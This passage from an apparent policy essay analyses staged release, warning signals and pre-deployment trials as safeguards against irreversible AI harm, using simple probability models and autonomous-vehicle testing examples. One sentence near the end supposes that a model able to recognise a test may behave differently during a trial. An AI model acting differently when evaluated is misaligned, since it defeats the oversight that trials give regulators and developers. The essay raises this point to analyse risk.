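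The ten still expect to pay 3.20 each, 1.20 more than with the safe option, so nobody would volunteer to go first. The ninety save 0.80 each and could cover the ten's extra cost by paying about 0.13 each. Staged release therefore needs a planner, a regulator or a contract to arrange it.

Staging protects only the people who have not yet started. If the first failure harmed everyone, including those who had stayed with the safe option, waiting would not protect the ninety. A pathogen engineered with an AI system's help would be a failure of this kind. In such cases, the group would need to learn of the danger before the first severe failure.

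### Can warnings arrive first?

The usual reply to the problem of irreversible harm is that smaller failures will come first. Developers can test a system and deliberately attack it before release (red teaming), and they can release it in stages. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study such a policy, in which the regulator chooses between immediate release and a sandbox trial, and after a trial either allows the release or withdraws the system. They find that a tax on harm does worse than this policy because developers have different beliefs about how dangerous their systems are, and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. In a newspaper column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans likewise prefers small experiments to a pause, so that harms appear while the damage can still be limited.

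Warnings can be very valuable. Suppose a lone user gets stuck after the first severe failure, but a bad option also gives harmless warnings at rate w, after which the user can stop. The cutoff is then

(2 + w)/(8 + w).

This is 0.25 without warnings, 0.45 if warnings are three times as frequent as severe failures, and 0.65 if they are nine times as frequent.

This works only if bad options give warnings. If half of them give warnings at rate 3 and the other half fail severely without warning, the cutoff drops from 0.45 to 0.32. A quiet period can also make users too confident that an option is safe. A user who starts with a 0.40 probability that an option is bad, and assumes that every bad option gives warnings, would lower that probability to about 0.01 after one quiet unit of time. The correct figure is 0.11, because most bad options that stay quiet that long are the kind that give no warning.

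Warnings must also be frequent enough to appear during a trial. California requires makers of driverless cars to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one, and to submit a safety case, before they apply to deploy, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A bad car that injures someone once per million miles on average would complete one of these phases without an injury 95% of the time, so a clean record would lower a belief of 0.40 that the car is bad only to 0.39. If the car also had a visible near miss every 10,000 miles on average, a phase without any near misses would lower that belief to less than 0.01.

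The trial must also resemble later use. A fault that appears only when thousands of people use a system at once, or only when someone attacks it, will not show up in a trial with a small, cooperative group. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently during the trial.

Waymo's closed-lane incidents were useful warnings. They happened repeatedly, involved the same behaviour that could have killed a worker, and were acted on by both the company and the regulator before anyone was hurt. SB 53 and the AI Act would capture few similar warnings about language models, because they mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm.
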